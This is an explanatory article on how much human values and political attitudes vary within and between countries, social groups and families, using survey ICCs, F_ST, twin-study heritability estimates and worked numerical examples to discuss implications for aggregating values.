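# How much human values differ between individuals, groups and countries, and what this means for combining them

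## Values, aggregation and how variation is divided

People disagree about morality and politics both within and between countries. Suppose two strangers, one from the Netherlands and one from Poland, disagree about whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end their life. We could work out who holds which view from their nationalities if nearly all disagreement were between countries, but knowing their nationalities would be almost useless if nearly all of it were between individuals within each country. Psychologists, political scientists and geneticists have tried to measure where real disagreements lie between these extremes, and their results bear on how a society, or several together, might combine many people's values into one decision.

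A *value* is a broad goal that a person treats as important across situations, such as security or benevolence. In *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values*, Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues (2020) describe values as abstract ideals that guide actions and express needs. The psychologist Schwartz (2022) adds that each person ranks their values by importance. For example, most people want both safety and freedom but differ in which they would give up first.

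An *attitude* is narrower than a value. It is a person's evaluation of a particular issue, act or policy, such as assisted dying. Most attitudes involve several values, so any one value only loosely predicts an attitude. Two people who both care about benevolence can still disagree about assisted dying, because one thinks of the patient's pain and the other of pressure on the old and sick.

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's values or preferences into a single decision or set of decisions. Examples include majority voting, averaging everyone's answers, and giving each country one vote in an assembly.

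### How researchers measure values and attitudes

Much of the evidence on values rests on Schwartz's theory of basic values, which distinguishes ten: self-direction (freedom, creativity), stimulation (a varied life), hedonism (pleasure), achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (loyalty, honesty) and universalism (equality, protecting the environment). The theory arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition, while power and achievement are opposite universalism and benevolence. According to Hanel and colleagues, research in more than 80 countries has confirmed this pattern. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) set out a way to measure these values in the European Social Survey, which interviews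 representative samples of Europeans. Respondents read short descriptions of people with different priorities and rate how much each person is like them.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers moral concerns more directly. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes the original as 30 items in two formats. In one half, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they judge right and wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other half, they agree or disagree with moral statements, such as that people should avoid disgusting acts even when these harm nobody. The answers give scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The same researchers built a newer version with data from 25 populations. It splits fairness into equality (the same treatment and shares for all) and proportionality (rewards that match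 contributions).

Political scientists more often work with attitudes. They ask people to place themselves on a left-right scale or to give their views on single issues such as abortion, immigration or taxes. These answers correlate with the moral scores. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* summarises the usual finding that progressives put care and equality first, while conservatives treat all six foundations as important and rate loyalty, authority and purity much higher than progressives do.

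### Dividing the spread by hand

All these instruments produce numbers, and their spread can be divided in the same way. Suppose six people rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10. The three in country A give 4, 6 and 8, and the three in country B give 6, 8 and 10. The average of all six ratings is 7. The total spread is the sum of the squared distances from 7, which is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 22.

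If each person held their country's average value, 6 in A and 8 in B, everyone would be 1 away from the overall average of 7, and the squares would add up to 6. This is the spread between countries. The spread within countries is based on each person's distance from their own country's average. These distances are −2, 0 and 2 in each country, so their squares add up to 8 per country and 16 in total. The two parts always add up to the whole, here 6 + 16 = 22. Differences between countries therefore account for 6/22, or 27%, of the total spread.

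There are nine ways to pair a person from A with a person from B. The person from B scores higher in six of them, the person from A in one, and two are ties.

Researchers usually report a close relative of this share, the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

ICC = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance)

Shieh (2012), in *A comparison of two indices for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, points out that the same number is the correlation between the answers of two people from the same group. It is 0 when people from the same group are no more alike than any two people, and 1 when everyone in a group gives the same answer.

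The formula refers to whole populations, and 27% is a poor estimate of it from six people. An average of three people depends heavily on which three the researcher happens to draw, so even two countries with identical populations would usually show different averages in such a small sample. The simple share counts that luck as a difference between countries, and for this reason, as Shieh explains, it runs too high. The remedy is to subtract the luck. Within each country the estimated variance is 16/4 = 4 (six people minus two country averages leaves a divisor of 4). Averages of three people would therefore vary by 4/3 through chance alone. The observed averages, 6 and 8, have a variance of 2. That leaves 2 − 4/3 = 2/3 for real differences between countries, and 2/3 divided by (2/3 + 4) is 14%. Textbooks reach the same figure from "mean squares", the sums of squares after division by their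 divisors, here 6/1 = 6 between countries and 16/4 = 4 within:

ICC = (6 − 4) / (6 + 2 × 4) = 2/14 = 14%

The 2 in the denominator is the number of people per country minus one. With only six scores, even 14% is little better than a guess. The corrected eta-squared, another estimator that Shieh compares, is negative for these scores, and researchers would normally report it as zero. In a real survey with a thousand people in each of sixty countries, the three figures would typically differ by only a fraction of a percentage point.

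The table translates an ICC into a comparison between the two strangers, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. In the last column, one stranger's country is one standard deviation above the average country and the other's is one standard deviation below it.

| ICC | Typical gap between two compatriots, compared with two people from different countries | Chance that the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher |
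|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% smaller | 63% |
| 0.10 | 5% smaller | 68% |
| 0.25 | 13% smaller | 79% |
| 0.50 | 29% smaller | 92% |

At an ICC of 0.10, someone who uses nationality to guess which of two people holds a value more strongly will be wrong about one time in three, even when the two countries' averages are fairly far apart.

### Levels below the country

"Within countries" is a mixed bag. Countries contain social groups, such as religious communities, classes and the supporters of a party. Groups contain families, and families contain individuals. Below the individual there is one more layer, error, because the same person may tick a different box next week without any change of values. The full division therefore has five terms:

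total variance = country + social group + family + individual + error

The nesting is untidy in practice, since Catholics live in many countries and some families vote for three parties.

Suppose, for illustration, that the five terms made up 10%, 10%, 15%, 35% and 30% of the total. A single survey that recorded only people's countries would show 10% between countries and 90% within them. A reader who called the 90% "individual" would overstate the individual part by a factor of more than two. Wilms, Lanwehr and Kastenmüller (2020) prove in *Do We Overestimate the Within-Variability* that error increases the within-group variance but leaves the between-group variance unchanged. Twin researchers divide the variance differently, and their best-known figure, heritability, is the share of a population's variance associated with genetic differences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Heritability*).

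Moving between these levels also assumes that a score means much the same thing at each, which is not always true. Geert Hofstede, who pioneered the comparison of national cultures, identified four dimensions on which countries differ and found no matching dimensions among individuals. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010), in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different*, checked Schwartz's values for the same problem, with data from 53 and 66 countries. They compared which values go together among individuals with which go together among country averages. The two patterns were substantially similar, though not identical, so it is reasonable to divide the spread in these values between countries and individuals.

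### What everybody shares

Variance measures only how much people differ from one another. Adding 2 points to everyone's score raises the average but leaves the variance unchanged, because the distances between scores stay the same. Dividing the variance among individuals, groups and countries therefore leaves out whatever all humans have in common.

"90% individual" can describe a population that is deeply split or one that is close to unanimous. Suppose a survey asked 1,000 people in each of ten countries whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, and all but 30 of the 10,000 answered yes. All the variance would come from those 30 answers. Even if all 30 people lived in the same country, about 97% of the variance would lie within countries. A headline reporting that moral differences on this question are 97% within countries would then be true, even though 99.7% of people agree.

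Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, examined three large international datasets and found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence. This agreement can be seen in the averages but not in shares of variance. The geneticist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, made the parallel point about genes. The genetic variance in a trait may be small because genes matter little to it, or because everyone carries the same version of genes that matter a great deal, and the analysis of variance cannot distinguish the two cases.

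### Limits of a variance share

A variance share applies only to the population, question and time it was measured for. Lewontin called this kind of analysis local, meaning that its result depends on who and what happened to be in the population. If country B in the example is replaced with a country C whose people score 1, 3 and 5, the simple share between countries rises from 27% to 46%, even though the scores in A are the same. So a figure from twenty European countries may not hold for the world, and a figure for tradition may not hold for pleasure. A high share also does not mean that a trait is fixed. Lewontin pointed out that a simple change in the environment could completely alter even a trait with a heritability of 1.0, the highest possible.

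The share between countries is also a ratio, though people often read it as an amount. If the scores change to 5, 6 and 7 in A and 7, 8 and 9 in B, the country averages stay the same, but the spread within countries falls from 16 to 4. The share between countries rises from 27% to 60% only because people within each country have become more alike. If every distance in the original example instead shrinks to a tenth of its size, the share stays at 27%, even though almost no disagreement is left. Measuring how much people disagree therefore requires the spread itself, in points on the scale, as well as the share.

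Finally, dividing variance into shares does not show what causes it. If two men lay bricks, Lewontin wrote, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to divide the wall between them by volume. Laws, schools and churches act on people who already differ in temperament and upbringing, and the same school may push two children in opposite directions, so that its influence appears as variance within the country. Conversely, a gap between two countries may come from their mix of ages or religions, or from the questionnaire. Atari and colleagues cite work on the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire which found that researchers cannot compare the raw scores of Iranians and Americans, because the two populations differ in how they respond to the items. Lewontin also showed that removing one source of variation can increase the total,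 so if every country adopted the same institutions, the spread of values would not necessarily shrink by the country share, or at all.

### Why aggregation might depend on the split

Suppose the six scores are also the policy settings that each person wants, and each person's loss is the squared distance between the policy and their score. A universal scheme sets one policy for all six people, and the best single setting, 7, leaves a total loss of 22. A group-based scheme sets the policy at 6 in A and 8 in B, which removes the 6 points of loss due to differences between the countries and leaves the 16 due to differences within them. An individual scheme gives each person the policy they want and removes those 16 as well, but it is possible only where neighbours can choose differently, as they can with diet but not with a border.

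## Surveys of values across countries and social groups

In the six-person example, giving each country its own policy removed 27% of the loss that remained under a single policy. For real populations, this figure depends on how much countries differ, and researchers disagree widely about that. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) reports that some researchers have concluded that culture accounts for as little as 2% of the variance in people's psychology, while others put it as high as 36% for certain aspects of life. Much of this range arises because researchers asked about different things. Countries differ greatly on sex and religion, but fairly little on science and most of Schwartz's ten values.

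### Basic values

Fischer and Schwartz concluded from three datasets that countries mostly agree on value priorities. In the first, 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries answered the Schwartz Value Survey. In the second, 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries compared themselves with Schwartz's short descriptions of people. The third covered 84,887 people in 62 countries and came from the World Values Survey (WVS), a long-running series of interviews with national samples. Each dataset has a different weakness. For instance, students and teachers are not typical citizens, and the second dataset covers only Europe. Because the pattern appears in all three, the weakness of any one dataset is less likely to explain it.

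Fischer and Schwartz looked at how much values differ between countries and how much people within a country agree on them. If a culture is a set of shared values, those values should differ between countries, and people within each country should agree on them. Only conformity, which covers obedience, politeness and self-restraint, came close to this pattern. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong.

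Fischer and Schwartz also checked whether the questionnaires might have hidden real differences. In a country where most people pray every day, someone who prays once a week may call religion only moderately important, because they compare themselves with their neighbours, while a person with the same habits in a secular country calls it very important. Psychologists call this a reference-group effect, and it would make country averages look more alike than the people are. Fischer and Schwartz ruled it out as an explanation of their results, along with response styles such as a habit of agreeing with everything or of choosing the ends of the scale.

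Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015) report in *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”* that the importance of God in people's lives had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.30 in the World Values Survey (WVS) samples. Other kinds of question had lower ICCs.

Schwartz later changed his definition of culture because agreement on values within countries is low. On his revised view, a country's culture consists of the expectations that people meet in its schools, laws and workplaces, and different people respond to these in different ways. Country averages can then reflect the culture even if few citizens hold the average values, but they remain a poor guide to what a particular citizen wants.

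Values about work also vary more within countries than between them. *Differences in work values* (2014) applied random-effects models, which estimate the variance at each level, to individual answers about the values that Hofstede had used to compare countries. About 85% of the variation was within countries, although this figure is somewhat too high because it includes error in people's answers. The paper also cites an earlier finding by Gerhart and Fang that values varied more between organisations than between countries.

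### Which topics divide countries

Palikot, Haas and Kryś compared topics on a much larger scale. They calculated the country ICC for each of 243 variables in the seventh wave of the WVS, which surveyed 87,882 people in 59 countries. They then averaged the ICCs by topic, once using the survey's own sections and once using seven topics to which 20 trained judges had assigned the questions.

Saucier and colleagues had earlier asked the same question with different material. In 2012 they recruited students in 33 countries with about two thirds of the world's population, and paid most of them around $20 to complete an online survey. The survey had 281 main items from 17 sources, including Schwartz's values, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a personality test. They dropped three countries with small samples and calculated the simple share of variance between countries (eta-squared) for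 each item.

| Topic | Palikot and colleagues: national samples, 59 countries | Saucier and colleagues: students, 30 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 26% | 34% |
| Sexuality | 31% | – |
| Ethnic nationalism | – | 23% |
| Everyday customs | – | 22% |
| Corruption | 17% | – |
| Migration | 17% | – |
| Family roles and obligations | – | 16% |
| Economy | 13% | – |
| Moral foundations | – | 12% |
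| Science and technology | 9% | – |
| Schwartz's basic values | – | 8% |
| Personality | – | 7% |

Countries differ much more in religion than in basic values. Among the students, nationality accounted for 39% of the variance in how often people pray or study scripture in private, but for only 8% on average in Schwartz's values, hardly more than in personality. Saucier and colleagues noted with some surprise that the largest differences were not in values, individualism or similar concepts, on which cross-cultural psychologists have built much of their field. Yet even on the most divisive questions in the survey, most of the variation was among people of the same country, and no variable in the analysis by Palikot and colleagues had a country share above 50%.

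How much countries differ on family depends on what the survey asks. Palikot and colleagues found that the importance of family hardly varies by country, but the students in the other survey disagreed along national lines about what a family should be like. The country share was 22% for whether the father should be its head and 27% for whether men and women have different roles in society. People in most countries can therefore share a broad value and still differ over the arrangements they think it requires. Combining broad values will involve less disagreement between countries than combining attitudes to specific policies.

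Both studies have weaknesses that affect the size of the figures more than the order of the topics. Students may resemble each other across countries more than other people do, which would make the shares too low. This does not seem to have mattered much for religion, since the figure from students was higher than the one from representative samples. Differences in how people use rating scales could make the shares too high. When Saucier and colleagues rescaled each person's answers to have the same average and spread, the share for religion fell from 34% to 26%, but religion still ranked first.

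For everyday customs, a high share of variance between countries is only weak evidence that values differ. Those items asked students to describe their society, for example whether mothers there sleep with their children well past the age of two (30%), and accurate observers of the same country should agree about its customs whatever they value. But this format does not always produce a high share. Questions about how strictly a country enforces its norms also used it, and only 7% of the variance in the answers lay between countries.

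Palikot and colleagues ran several checks, some of which provide less independent evidence than they seem to. They repeated the analysis with a method called within-and-between analysis, and the results correlated at 0.98 with the ICCs. But that method essentially takes the square root of the between-country share divided by the within-country share, and the ICC is made up of the same quantities. They also replaced the countries with seven cultural zones, 791 regions, and 3,524 towns and villages, and the ranking of the variables stayed much the same, with correlations above 0.92. Some of this agreement is also automatic, because everyone in a town lives in the same country, so a difference between two countries also shows up as a difference between their towns.

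Changing the set of countries made a bigger difference. Adding the European Values Study gave data on 88 countries and about 147,000 people, but for only 139 of the variables. The ICCs from this more Western sample correlated at just 0.60 with the original ones. The new countries lowered the country share on topics where they resembled the average country and each other, and could raise it on topics where their answers were near one end of the scale. Sexuality and religion are likely to rank near the top in any broad sample, but the exact percentages depend on which countries are included.

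It is unclear why countries differ more on some topics than on others. Palikot and colleagues suggest that societies have had longer to diverge over old matters such as religion than over recent ones such as science, or that more factors shape religion. They also suggest that evolution may leave societies little room to neglect children but much room to differ in how they regulate sex. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results and acknowledge that none fits every topic. For example, the age of a topic does not explain why countries differ so much over sexuality.

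### Ethnicity, class and party inside countries

Familiar social groups account for little of the variance in values within countries. In *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015) used the combined World and European Values Surveys from 1981 to 2008 to predict people's answers to each question in each country from their age, sex, education and household income. On average, these four characteristics accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Adding ethnic group, or language where it is a better marker of ethnicity, raised the figure to 4.1%.

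Ethnicity nevertheless made a statistically significant difference to answers on 43% of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The figure was 67% in South Asia and 62% in sub-Saharan Africa, but only 17% in Latin America. The average question had about 1,500 respondents per country, and in a sample that large even a small difference between groups can be statistically significant.

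Desmet and colleagues then measured disagreement directly, as the chance that two random people from the same country give different answers to a random question. The average was 53%, ranging from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia. This measure had almost no correlation with a country's ethnic diversity (−0.03). Pakistan, for example, is ethnically diverse but fairly uniform in its answers, while the reverse is true of South Korea.

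The explanation is that people disagree nearly as often with members of their own ethnic group. To show this, the economists borrowed a measure from population genetics called F<sub>ST</sub>:

F<sub>ST</sub> = (disagreement in the whole population − average disagreement within groups) / disagreement in the whole population

F<sub>ST</sub> between ethnic groups within countries was 1.2%. In a country where two random people disagree 53% of the time, two people of the same ethnicity would disagree a little over 52% of the time. F<sub>ST</sub> between countries was 7.4%, higher than between ethnic groups in any single country, including India, where ethnic groups differed most.

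A country share of 7.4% is at the low end of the range in the table above, partly because F<sub>ST</sub> ignores the order of the answers. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of people choose them in one country, but 10%, 10%, 40% and 40% in another. If we number the options from 1 to 4, 29% of the variance lies between the countries. F<sub>ST</sub> is only 12%, because it treats "strongly agree" as equally far from "agree" and from "strongly disagree". Numbering the options suits decisions where a result close to a person's own answer is almost as good for them, such as the level of a tax. F<sub>ST</sub> suits decisions where any answer except a person's own is equally bad.

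UCLA Anderson Review's *Cultural Polarization Isn’t New — But Its Alignment With Political Divisions Is* describes later work in which the same economists looked for the grouping that would reduce disagreement most. They used data from 81 countries, with about 200 questions per country. Sorting people by gender reduced disagreement within groups by an average of 1.26%, compared with 3.4% for ethnicity and 4.4% for income. When an algorithm sorted people into two to five clusters by their answers alone, disagreement fell by 40%. Because the algorithm was designed to maximize this reduction, 40% is best read as an upper limit. The results show that people's answers do form clusters, but that age, sex, income and ethnicity are weak predictors of which cluster someone belongs to.

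In the United States, religious values separated the clusters most, followed by trust and participation in civic life. The gaps between clusters on the importance of religion and on whether abortion is justifiable were each more than twice the world average. The American clusters also differed more in party support than those in any other country, although cultural polarisation overall was about average. The economists concluded that the parties had come to represent divisions that already existed. Party is an unusual kind of group because people can choose the one that fits their values, so a strong link between party and values does not show that parties shape values. The same caution applies to religion wherever people are free to leave it.

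### Two analyses that disagree about countries

Two papers from 2026 appear to contradict each other on whether country matters more than other groups. Both are about training or testing language models to answer as people from different backgrounds would, but the analyses discussed here use only human answers from the WVS.

In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that survey answers differed more by country than by education, income, age or gender. They divided respondents into small groups, such as women aged 18 to 24 in a given country, and compared pairs of groups that differed in exactly one characteristic. For each pair they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when both groups choose each answer at the same rate and rises as their answers become less alike. The average was 0.478 for pairs that differed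 in country, 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender. A randomly chosen pair that differs in country is further apart than one that differs in education roughly 82% of the time.

*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) emphasised disagreement within countries. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict survey answers from attributes such as country, religion, income and occupation. Each tree repeatedly splits respondents by one attribute, and the researchers scored each attribute by how much its splits separated people who gave different answers. For some domains, religion, income or occupation scored well above country.

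The simplest explanation for the difference is that the studies compared country with different sets of other factors. Jian and colleagues did not include religion or occupation. They also averaged over all questions, whereas Zhu and colleagues' finding concerns particular domains.

A deeper reason is that the two methods hold different things constant. Suppose one country is 90% religious and another is 10% religious, and that in both countries 80% of religious people and 20% of secular people think divorce is wrong. Then 74% of people in the religious country hold this view, compared with 26% in the secular one. If we compare young women in one country with young women in the other, country seems to make a large difference, because religion changes along with it. But once a decision tree has split people by religion, country adds nothing. The matched pairs attribute to country every difference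 that comes with it, while the random forest divides importance between overlapping attributes. The random forest also tends to give more importance to attributes with many levels, which favours income over sex.

The same example shows that two groups can be far apart even when people within each group differ widely. Although the countries are 48 percentage points apart, only 23% of the variance in views on divorce lies between them. Religion accounts for 36%, and the other 64% is among people of the same religion. The Jensen–Shannon figures compare groups, so they do not measure how much individuals differ. They are also too high in absolute terms when groups are small, because two small samples from the same population will often differ by chance. In one example from Jian and colleagues, young Ethiopians in a certain income bracket split 62.5% to 37.5%, which is what five people out of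 eight would produce. Some of the 0.214 for gender is probably due to chance in the same way.

The more useful analysis depends on the decision. A government setting one divorce law for a whole country cares about the 74% and the 26%, whatever produces them. Someone trying to guess what a particular person thinks would do better to ask about religion first.

### Many small differences

The shares so far each describe a single question, but a group can also be distinctive in its combination of views. Suppose that two groups of equal size differ by half a standard deviation on every question, which gives an ICC of about 6%. If we had to guess someone's group from one answer, the best method would be to choose the group whose average is closer to it, and we would be wrong 40% of the time. If we instead added up their answers to 25 such questions, we would be wrong only 11% of the time, provided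 the answers are unrelated to each other within each group. The error falls because the noise in individual answers partly cancels out, while the small differences between the groups add up.

Real answers are correlated. Someone who values tradition is also more likely to value conformity, so the second answer repeats part of what the first one revealed. If each pair of answers has a correlation of r within groups, the distance between the groups on the total of k answers, in standard deviations, is:

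distance = 0.5 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

The table shows how often we would guess the wrong group, assuming that answers follow a bell curve.

| Number of questions | Uncorrelated answers | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 29% | 32% | 34% |
| 25 | 11% | 25% | 30% |
| 100 | 1% | 22% | 29% |

Even weak correlations make most of the extra questions redundant. At r = 0.2, the error never falls below about 29%, no matter how many questions we ask.

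Correlations between values can also make it easier to identify a person's group, if the groups differ in a way that individuals within them seldom do. Imagine that within both groups people who care about tradition tend to care about security too, with a correlation of 0.5, but that one group is higher on tradition and lower on security. Guessing a person's group from the difference between their two scores is then wrong 31% of the time, compared with 36% if the two values were unrelated. If one group were higher on both values, guesses would be wrong 39% of the time. We therefore cannot work out how distinctive a country is from ICCs alone, but also need to know how its values are related.

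*Coming Apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2023) measured the cultural distance between groups in the United States by how well one can infer a person's group from their social attitudes, media use, purchases, use of time or choice of baby names. By this measure, liberals and conservatives have moved further apart in their social attitudes over four decades, and rich and poor have too, to some extent.

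Groups can be distinguishable even when differences between them account for a small share of the variation in answers, as the many-questions argument shows. Desmet and colleagues give an extreme case with one question and four possible answers. If one group splits evenly between the first two answers and the other between the last two, any answer reveals a person's group, yet F<sub>ST</sub> is only 33%.

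People can still differ widely from other members of their group, however, even when we can identify the group from their answers. With 25 uncorrelated questions, we guess the right group 89% of the time. But if we compare a person with one random member of their own group and one random member of the other, the member of the other group will have the more similar answers about 37% of the time. The extra questions also don't increase the share of the squared loss that a separate policy for each group could remove. Such policies would still remove only about 6% of the loss on each question, and so 6% of the total.

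Small gaps can still decide votes. If two countries are half a standard deviation apart and people choose between options on either side of the midpoint, 60% in one country and 40% in the other will support the same option. The majorities are opposed even though differences between the countries make up only 6% of the variation. There is also evidence that small gaps between groups affect politics. Desmet and colleagues found that civil conflict was more likely where ethnicity and values overlapped more, while ethnic diversity and cultural diversity by themselves had only weak effects. In an article for ProMarket, Desmet and Wacziarg add that countries with wider cultural divides between ethnic groups also have lower incomes and provide fewer public goods. These findings compare countries, so poverty or bad government might be widening the divides, but they are a good reason not to dismiss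 group differences that make up only 1% of the variation.

### Changes over time

Results from a single survey wave may soon be out of date. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), whose results Palikot and colleagues summarise, found that values emphasising tolerance and self-expression have diverged across the world, especially between rich Western countries and the rest, while countries in the same region have become more alike. A world average of these values therefore represents fewer people than it used to, though a regional average may represent more.

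Countries can diverge without the country share rising much, because the share is a ratio. If the share starts at 10% and the standard deviation of the country averages grows by a fifth, the share rises to about 14%. If differences within countries also grow by a fifth, it stays at 10%.

Differences in values within a country can grow over time. In *The Cultural Divide*, Desmet and Wacziarg (2021) studied the General Social Survey, which has run in the United States since 1972, and found that individuals have become more different from each other in recent decades. The divides between religious groups and between political camps have also widened. UCLA Anderson Review reports that cultural polarisation in the United States has changed little since the 1980s, but that finding concerns the distance between clusters of like-minded people. Two Americans can become more likely to disagree on an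 average question while the main clusters stay about as far apart, and the divide between parties can widen simply because people with different values sort themselves into different parties.

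## Twin, adoption and DNA studies

Most surveys interview one adult per household, so they can show that people in the same country disagree, but not whether two sisters disagree as much as two strangers. Behavioural geneticists, who study why people in a population differ, try to answer this by comparing relatives. They rely mainly on twins and use adoptive families and DNA to check the results.

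### How the twin method works

Identical twins have practically the same genes. Fraternal twins, like ordinary siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up with the same parents, neighbours and schools. If identical twins agree with each other more than fraternal twins do, twin researchers attribute the extra agreement to genes.

The method divides the variance in a trait into three parts. *Heritability* (h²) is the share associated with genetic differences. The *shared environment* (c²) covers non-genetic influences that make people raised together alike, such as a religious upbringing that affects both twins equally. The *non-shared environment* (e²) covers all non-genetic influences that make twins differ, such as separate friends or an illness that only one of them had. It also includes random error in their answers, unless researchers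 correct for it.

Identical twins have all of h² and c² in common, while fraternal twins have c² but only half of h². The correlations between their scores are therefore:

identical twins: r<sub>MZ</sub> = h² + c²

fraternal twins: r<sub>DZ</sub> = ½h² + c²

MZ and DZ stand for monozygotic (from one egg) and dizygotic (from two). The difference between the correlations is half of h², and the three parts add up to 1, so:

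h² = 2(r<sub>MZ</sub> − r<sub>DZ</sub>)

c² = 2r<sub>DZ</sub> − r<sub>MZ</sub>

e² = 1 − r<sub>MZ</sub>

We can try these formulas on two traits that predict many political attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience, convention and collective security. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites correlations from an earlier sample of German twins. The researchers had combined the twins' own answers with ratings by people who knew them to remove random error.

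| Trait | r<sub>MZ</sub> | r<sub>DZ</sub> | Genes (h²) | Shared environment (c²) | Non-shared environment (e²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | .88 | .60 | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| Social dominance | .66 | .62 | 8% | 58% | 34% |

Fraternal twins are about equally alike in both traits, yet the heritabilities are far apart because the formula doubles the gap between the identical and fraternal twin correlations, along with any error in that gap. If the fraternal correlation for social dominance had been .52 instead of .62, its heritability would have been 28% instead of 8%. The 8% estimate is probably too low. Kandler, Instinske and Bell report that earlier studies found an average heritability of about 30% for social dominance, and in their own data genes explained similar shares of the variation in the two traits.

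The non-shared part is more reliable because it depends only on the correlation between identical twins. In the new data, after correction for error, it was 14% for authoritarianism and 37% for social dominance, close to the 12% and 34% in the table.

The formulas can also give impossible answers. In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2015) asked 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 about eight of Schwartz's values. For achievement, the correlation was .49 between identical twins but only .04 between fraternal twins of the same sex. From these correlations, the formulas give a heritability of 90% and a shared environment effect of −41%. One possible reason is that some genes only have an effect in combination, and fraternal twins share few of these combinations, while identical twins share them all. Chance probably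 played a part too, since the correlation between fraternal twins of opposite sexes was .20, and there is no obvious reason why they should be more alike than fraternal twins of the same sex.

### Parents who resemble each other

The simple formulas assume that people choose partners at random, but the German twins' parents correlated with each other at .45 for authoritarianism and .42 for social dominance. Kandler, Instinske and Bell also cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that found a correlation of .58 between partners' political values.

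When partners resemble each other genetically, their children receive similar genes from both sides. Fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genetic variation, while identical twins still share all of it. This narrows the gap in genetic similarity between the two kinds of twins, so twin-study formulas underestimate the influence of genes and overestimate that of the shared environment.

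Let g be the correlation between the parents' genetic predispositions. If couples have matched in this way for many generations, fraternal twins share ½(1 + g) of the genetic variance instead of ½, and the first formula becomes:

h² = 2(r<sub>MZ</sub> − r<sub>DZ</sub>) / (1 − g)

For authoritarianism, a g of .2 raises heritability from 56% to 70% and lowers the shared environment from 32% to 18%. With a g of .3, heritability is 80% and the shared environment is 8%. The same correction has little effect for social dominance, where a g of .3 raises heritability only from 8% to 11%.

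The true value of g is hard to determine. It could well be .3 or more if people choose partners for their authoritarianism itself, but it could be close to zero if couples are alike only because they met in the same church or town.

Researchers therefore add other relatives to the analysis. A *nuclear twin family model* uses the answers of twins, their parents and sometimes their other siblings, and also estimates the effects of partner choice. In the earlier German sample, such a model reduced the estimates of the shared environment for both traits. The remaining shared influences came mainly from the twins' own generation, such as common friends, and not from their parents.

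### Values and political attitudes

In the study of German children's values, identical twins' values correlated at about .36 on average and fraternal twins' at about .17. In the family model, genes accounted for 26% of the variance and the non-shared environment, including error, for 65%. After correction for error, these figures were 37% and 50%. Most of the remaining 13% came from environments the twins shared, apart from their parents' influence. Parents' values accounted for about 1%, not counting the genes the parents passed on.

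Parents may still have a large influence on values. If nearly all parents teach their children to be kind, kindness will be common, but the teaching won't create differences between children from different families. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath point out that both parents and children rated benevolence as important and power as least important. Socialisation could produce this shared ranking without adding to the variance.

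Their averages also combine very different results for individual values. Heritability before correction ranged from 47% for achievement to 0% for security, though these figures are imprecise because they come from 138 pairs of identical twins. Twito and Knafo-Noam's *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most of them, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins, and the shared environment generally had weaker effects than genes. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. This range leaves out estimates too small to be significant, so the full results extend below 24.5%.

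The evidence on political attitudes comes from much larger samples. *Genetic influences on political ideologies* (Hatemi, Medland and colleagues, 2014) analysed 19 measures of ideology from five democracies. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across that study's 12,000 pairs of twins, genes accounted for 40% of the variance, shared environment for 18% and non-shared environment for 42%. The shared environment seems to matter slightly more for politics than for most psychological traits, where it typically accounts for less than 15% of the variance, according to *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*.

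Upbringing matters more for some political traits than for others. Kandler, Instinske and Bell studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. Parents influenced their children's authoritarianism through upbringing as well as genes, but the researchers found no significant effect of upbringing on social dominance. They suggest that relatives who depend on each other have to agree about obedience and tradition, but not about how groups in society should rank. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (2024), which analysed 708 complete pairs of Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71. Their best model included an effect of shared environment on authoritarianism but not on social dominance.

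### The dispute over moral foundations

Researchers disagree about whether scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire are heritable. In 2016, Kevin Smith and colleagues reported little evidence of heritability in a sample of Australian twins. If they were right, genes explain almost none of the measured differences in people's concern for care, loyalty or purity, although they contribute to differences in nearly every other psychological trait.

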